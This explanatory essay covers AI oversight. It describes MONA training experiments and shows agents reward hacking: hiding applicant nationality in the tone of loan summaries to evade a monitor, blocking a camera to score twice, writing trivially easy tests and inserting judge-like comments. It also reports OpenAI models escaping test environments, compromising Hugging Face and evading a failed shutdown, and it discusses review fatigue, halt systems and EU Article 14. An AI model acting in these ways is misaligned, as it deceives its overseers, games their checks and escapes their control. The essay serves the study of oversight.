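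In the next setting, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the decision that would be marked correct, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if it was correct and −1 if not, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

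The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, yet the monitor almost never penalised it, because the agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with $355 a year left after expenses. When the application listed the teacher as Welsh, the agent's summary was favourable. When an otherwise identical application listed the teacher as English, the summary was sceptical of the same finances. Changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's about the same.

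The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still hid them. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a miniature version of the SmartVault. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then get both boxes into the hole. Each move costs 0.01 points and the game lasts at most 50 moves, so even the slowest successful hack earns 1.5 points, compared with less than 1 for doing the task as intended.

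Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the original team's published data on neural networks.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on an agent that was already blocking the camera every time when training began. The agent unlearned the trick, so MONA can remove a learned hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

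In a simpler version without neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many moves ahead agents were trained to look. Those trained to look further ahead blocked the camera more often. When blocking it took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could safely be trained to look further ahead. Outside a toy problem, though, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes.

The results are good evidence that the mechanism works as described, but the settings were easy because none of the three experiments tested an agent that understood far more than its overseer. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the overseer's forecasts from a program that already played the game perfectly in the intended way. In the coding and loan experiments, the model giving the ratings was as capable as the agent.

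Ordinary training doesn't always lead to a hack, either. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but went back to competing, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Why the forecast must not use the outcome

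The natural way to improve a forecast, trying the step and seeing what happens, can bring back the hidden signals. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent was rewarded for summaries whose tone swayed the other model, and learned to write them.

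This approach rules out using a simulator to supply the approval during training. If the simulator is accurate, any hack that works in it earns credit again, whether or not the overseer understands the hack. Only hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out would be removed. Simulated flights like the racing drone's are still a reasonable way to test a finished agent.

Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. An overseer could set up a prediction market in which traders bet on how useful a step will be. Some traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well.

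In practice, a trained model would have to supply most of the forecasts, because people couldn't rate every step. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox, using one model to estimate the chance that a step belonged to the intended behaviour and another to estimate the chance that it belonged to the hack. The step's approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

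That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The design also needs labelled examples of the hack, but MONA is intended for overseers who don't have any. An overseer who did could just penalise the hack.

### How much performance foresight can recover

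Before MONA, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) warned that short-sighted training leaves people to work out which steps deserve credit, and so limits the agent's ingenuity. The experts who watched AlphaGo play move 37 would have forecast a low value for it. Farquhar and colleagues agree that such a move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

They reply that an agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer can accurately judge how well they would do if they took over from any given position. An agent that always takes the step with the best combination of immediate reward and forecast will do at least as well as the overseer, and sometimes better. If the overseer could forecast the result of perfect play from each position, the agent would play perfectly. For instance, someone with a checked endgame table could rate each chess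 move by the position it leads to, and a MONA agent could learn wins that no grandmaster understands. But the overseer would be relying on the table as a certificate, and few tasks outside chess and mathematics come with one.

More often the overseer has to recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, gives the example of a programmer who sees that a test covers an important unusual case, though they would never have thought to write it. The agent can also explain a step before the overseer rates it, which should recover some of the lost performance. Teaching the overseer should also help, as it helped grandmasters see the point of AlphaZero's bishop moves. But the agent can also learn to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be.

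Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how well the score measures what the overseer wants. In Go, any winning strategy is good, because winning is the whole goal. Suppose instead that 95 of every 100 high-scoring strategies that nobody foresaw are good and gain 1 each, and the other 5 are hacks that lose 100 each. Learning all of them would gain 95 and lose 500, so the overseer should give them up. If the hacks lost only 10 each, the overseer should keep them all.

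In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the possible losses were still small and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised developers to improve monitoring first. But they compare training an agent against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. They say a developer may need MONA earlier if even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

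### Steps that only look useful

An agent that can earn credit only by pleasing its overseer may learn to please instead of to help. One model persuaded a weaker judge by adding comments written as if by the judge. It did this within a single answer, so MONA would not have stopped it. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports similar behaviour in models rewarded for each step of a mathematical solution. Steps that looked like careful thinking received higher ratings, and one model learned to produce them without solving the problem. Others learned to write irrelevant messages such as "Happy Birthday". Some of this came from adding up the rewards of many steps, which MONA avoids, but the faulty ratings would mislead a MONA agent too.

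People's ratings are also flawed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users prefer fluent and confident answers even when such answers make them less sceptical, and argues that developers should check approval against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system.

Even careful experts can be poor at foreseeing what will work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out research ideas, some written by people and others by AI, spending about 100 hours on each. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the average effectiveness ratings that reviewers gave before and after the ideas were carried out.

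| Source of idea | Rating before the work | Rating after the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| People | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the AI's ideas may have been no worse. But reviewers had expected them to be clearly better, and an agent trained on those expectations would have learned to produce ideas that fall short of them.

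However, MONA can use much smaller steps than a research project. An overseer who rates one action at a time has less to predict and can correct mistakes along the way. Suppose an agent booking a restaurant table opens the menu instead of the booking page, and the overseer carelessly approves. The overseer can still reward the agent for going back, so the mistake wastes only a little time. Mistakes matter more if the step can't be undone, or if the overseer never sees why it was bad.

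MONA also does nothing about goals that an agent has acquired in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that an agent might learn to plan far ahead even if its training never rewarded it for doing so.

### Training that relies on the final result

Developers who compete on results have a strong reason to reward outcomes. *T1* (2026) trains a model to carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. The model's score depends on how many of a task's tests pass at the end, and training applies that score to the whole run, with no separate reward for individual steps. To discourage reward hacking, the developers remove tasks that are easy to exploit and adjust how they calculate the score.

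*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) rewards individual steps but recommends tying that credit to success on the whole task, so that an agent can't collect it for steps that don't contribute to it. MONA forbids tying credit to later success. The two recommendations conflict because they address different risks. A reliable final test is a good defence against inflated step ratings, but if the agent can corrupt that test, as it did when it wrote its own easy tests, tying credit to success brings the hack back.

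A company whose tests look reliable will probably see MONA's disadvantage but not its benefit. By design, a MONA agent usually gets a lower measured score than an ordinary agent. Its benefit appears only in a separate evaluation that the agent could not influence, and such an evaluation is hardest to build for the tasks where MONA would help most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves open whether methods of this kind can be made competitive.

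### Fast plans that could still pass

Whether an execution-dependent plan can earn approval depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safest for overseers to ask how they would finish the task themselves after this step. Suppose the agent has completed ten steps of the 40-step plan, where every step must be right. A person who gets each step right 90% of the time has a 4% chance of completing the other 30, so they would give even a perfect tenth step a very low rating. A machine that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has a 99.7% chance of completing them.

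Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for overseers to forecast how useful a step will be if the agent carries out the rest of the plan. Overseers can then approve plans that people can understand but not carry out. For example, when a large power station fails, a controller may have to switch off hundreds of industrial freezers and pumps within a second to keep the grid stable. An engineer can see why each shutdown helps, but nobody could make them all in time. The overseer should judge the agent's reliability from separate tests, so that its training scores don't influence the approval.

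When single actions are too small to judge, the overseer can rate larger steps. The racing drone's fastest run took about 376 rounds of motor commands per gate, and no one could say whether a single round was useful. But an expert could judge whether the drone leaves a gate at a good speed and angle for the next. Training could use ordinary rewards between gates and the expert's forecast at each gate. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar version of MONA, which adds the forecast to the rewards from a fixed number of steps.

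Hacks can still develop within a larger step, so each step has to be small enough that a hack within it can't do unacceptable harm. For a drone on a closed track, a step might cover a whole gate. But a one-minute step would have been long enough for Knight Capital's faulty router to build up about $150 million in unwanted positions.

A foreseeable purpose doesn't make a step safe, either. Every sale the fund's program made on the day of the flash crash had an obvious purpose, so an overseer at the fund would probably have approved them all.

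## Software agents that act faster than people can review

Knight Capital lost control of one order router. A company in 2026 may have dozens of AI agents working on its software at once, each choosing its own steps for hours, and nobody reviews most of what they do.

An agent of this kind is a language model running in a loop. The software around the model, called the *harness*, gives it a goal and tools for actions such as searching files, running a program or sending a message. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents. OpenAI describes models that may work alone for hours, days or weeks.

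An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day. Twenty such agents take 57,600, and a person who spent ten seconds reviewing each one would need 160 hours, or four working weeks, to review a single day's actions. A person could do most of these actions individually, unlike the X-29's corrections, but nobody could do all of them in eight hours.

Zhu and Cai find good evidence that agents can operate more and more kinds of systems, but weaker evidence that they finish reliably, recover from mistakes or produce work that others can check. They also warn against misreading a common measure of progress, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. An agent that scores eight hours fails at half of the tasks that would take a person eight hours, so the score doesn't mean it can safely work unattended for that long.

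### Five chances to step in

A manager might ask an agent to cut the company's online storage bill by 20%. The manager can step in when setting the goal, approving the plan, confirming an action, watching the work or inspecting the result.

The manager sets the goal in one sentence and doesn't mention that the company must keep its accounts for seven years, because everyone in the office knows this. The agent proposes to delete duplicate and unused files, and the manager approves. The plan is sensible, but it leaves the agent to decide later which files are unused. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

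The harness could instead ask the manager to confirm every deletion. If the agent makes 400 requests and two are mistakes, a manager who approves them all is right 99.5% of the time and may not notice that they have stopped reading. This is usually called *approval fatigue*.

Even a manager who reads every request can make a mistake, because a single request doesn't show what came before it. If the accounts exist in three copies, for example, the agent might ask on three different days to delete one as a duplicate. Each request sounds harmless, but approving all three would destroy the accounts. OpenAI says more generally that controls on single actions can't track where a long run is heading.

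A manager watching the agent work can see the history, but it goes by too fast to follow and is scattered across the agent's reasoning, commands and messages to other agents. Finding out why the agent changed its plan may be impossible in practice. The written reasoning helps, but Fortune (2026) cites research showing that it doesn't always reflect a model's actual goals.

Finally, the manager inspects the result and finds that the bill is down by 20% and every program still runs. The company discovers the loss when its auditors ask for the accounts.

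### Review at a company that doubled its output

Software teams keep unusually good records of how they inspect results. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reads it before accepting the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this practice at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

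The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Based on these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew to about nine times its earlier level.

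The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same author. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from overloaded reviewers.

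Despite all this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues reasonably take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. When a change breaks the product on its first day, somebody usually undoes it, so a large increase in such changes would have raised the revert rate.

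But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of writing a further fix. If a share *d* of changes are faulty, and a share *q* of those end in a revert, the revert rate is *dq*. If *d* doubled from 4% to 8% while *q* fell from a half to a quarter, the revert rate would stay at 2%, but the faults left in the product would rise from 2 to 6 per 100 changes. With 3.1 times as many changes, the total number of faults left in the product would be about nine times as high.

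The study does not show that this happened, although *q* could well fall when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that has become hard to maintain. The company they studied was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. They estimate that developers' own use of AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, and they can't tell how much of the rest of the doubling was due to AI.

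### Reviewers who lose practice

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cursory review makes later review worse. People who delegate more work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing when something is off. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Beginners may never acquire the expertise that oversight requires. If developers train new models on users' approvals, careless approvals also influence how those models behave.

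Bainbridge described a similar irony in 1983, but the steel mill operators only had to supervise. An agent's user also has their own work to do, and every careful check delays it. The paper recommends deliberate pauses before important decisions, interfaces that help a returning person catch up, rotation between overseers, and ways for people to keep practising the underlying skills.

Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI and developers' own accounts. Few studies have followed users of agents long enough to measure a loss of skill. The results from He and colleagues support the argument only in part. The rise in silent approvals looks like fatigue. But reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so they were not simply approving AI code without checking it.

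### The case for letting machines do the reading

People may not need to read the code. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) argues that a change should come with evidence that it works, such as automated tests and a manual check. Human reviewers can then focus on risk, intent and accountability.

A company could go further and leave all the reading to AI reviewers. Human reviewers were not very thorough even before the target. At the company He and colleagues studied, 61% of pull requests received no written comment from a human reviewer. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without getting tired. Programmers can also run tests to see what the program does, and they keep earlier versions of the code, so they can often undo a bad change quickly. Zhu and Cai note that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a list of changed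 lines may be easier to verify than a more capable agent that operates someone's account through the screen.

This argument is persuasive for changes that developers can test and undo, provided the agent doesn't write all the tests. In the MONA experiments, one agent learned to write the same easy test ten times.

An AI reviewer may also share the author's misunderstandings. If 5% of changes are faulty and the reviewer misses one fault in ten, 0.5% of all changes are faulty and get through. If the reviewer cannot detect half of the faults and misses a tenth of the others, the figure is 2.75%, more than five times as high. Companies can estimate the reviewer's miss rate by planting faults in test copies of the code and counting how many it catches. But the planted faults have to resemble the ones AI authors make, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated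 reviewers.

Outcome checks also come too late for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of an archive.

### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

When an agent is already doing something harmful, the overseer's last resort is to stop it. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

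In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. It also introduced a rule that, according to Fortune, requires monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately.

On 20 September, a research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

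OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the resulting pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which makes an agent more useful but can also lead it to do things nobody authorised.

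OpenAI now wants to settle more questions before a training run begins. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. By November it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

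With a safety case, the overseer judges one argument about the whole system instead of millions of actions. That argument can still be wrong about how safeguards combine. If a training run's isolation and its automatic shutdown each fail one time in 100, both will fail together one time in 10,000 only if the failures are independent. On 20 September both failed in the same run. That could have been bad luck, but a reviewer should ask for evidence of independence before multiplying the two failure rates.

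OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that the company has built to stop agents. It halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Whenever an agent needs the model's output for its next step, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses if staff or a monitor has flagged it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay comes from a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI aims to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, while services for customers have separate arrangements.

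The 35 seconds begin when a person or system decides to stop the job. If 1,000 agents each take one action a second, they complete 35,000 actions in that time, and they may have completed many more before the decision. The table combines hypothetical agents with OpenAI's delays.

| Delay | Length | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, once someone has decided on it | 35 seconds | 35,000 |
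| Alert and acknowledgement on 20 September | 18 minutes | 1.1 million |
| Longest delay under the August rule, after detection | 1 hour | 3.6 million |
| Alert, acknowledgement and manual stop on 20 September | 2 hours 48 minutes | 10 million |

If the 35,000 actions are edits to a copy of the company's files, staff can throw the copy away, but if they are emails to customers, the halt comes too late to stop them. A limit of one email per agent per hour would cap the total at 1,000 an hour, even if nobody noticed a problem. Knight Capital needed a position limit as well as a kill function for the same reason.

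The company could also hold each email before sending it. The hold has to last longer than the total time it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do and complete the halt. Under the August rule, a one-hour hold could be at least 35 seconds too short.

Halting an agent also leaves its work at whatever stage it had reached. A fallback controller steers an aircraft towards safety, but blocking further model output doesn't complete or undo a half-finished change to a database.

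### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes a stop button a legal requirement for some systems. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect anomalies;
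- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It adds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that tidies a company's files, for example, would usually fall outside Article 14 even after those dates.

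Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it, so the designers have to foresee what trouble will look like. The manager with the storage bill effectively had a stop button but no reason to press it, because every deletion seemed to fit the approved plan.

Reversing an action or halting safely also requires a safe state, which open-ended plans often lack. Staff can restore yesterday's files, for example, only if the agent hasn't deleted the backups.

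*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision. Article 14 gives regulators some room to address this, because it requires oversight measures to match a system's risks, autonomy and setting. For a system that takes thousands of actions a minute, regulators could reasonably ask for limits, delays and tested backups as well as a stop button.
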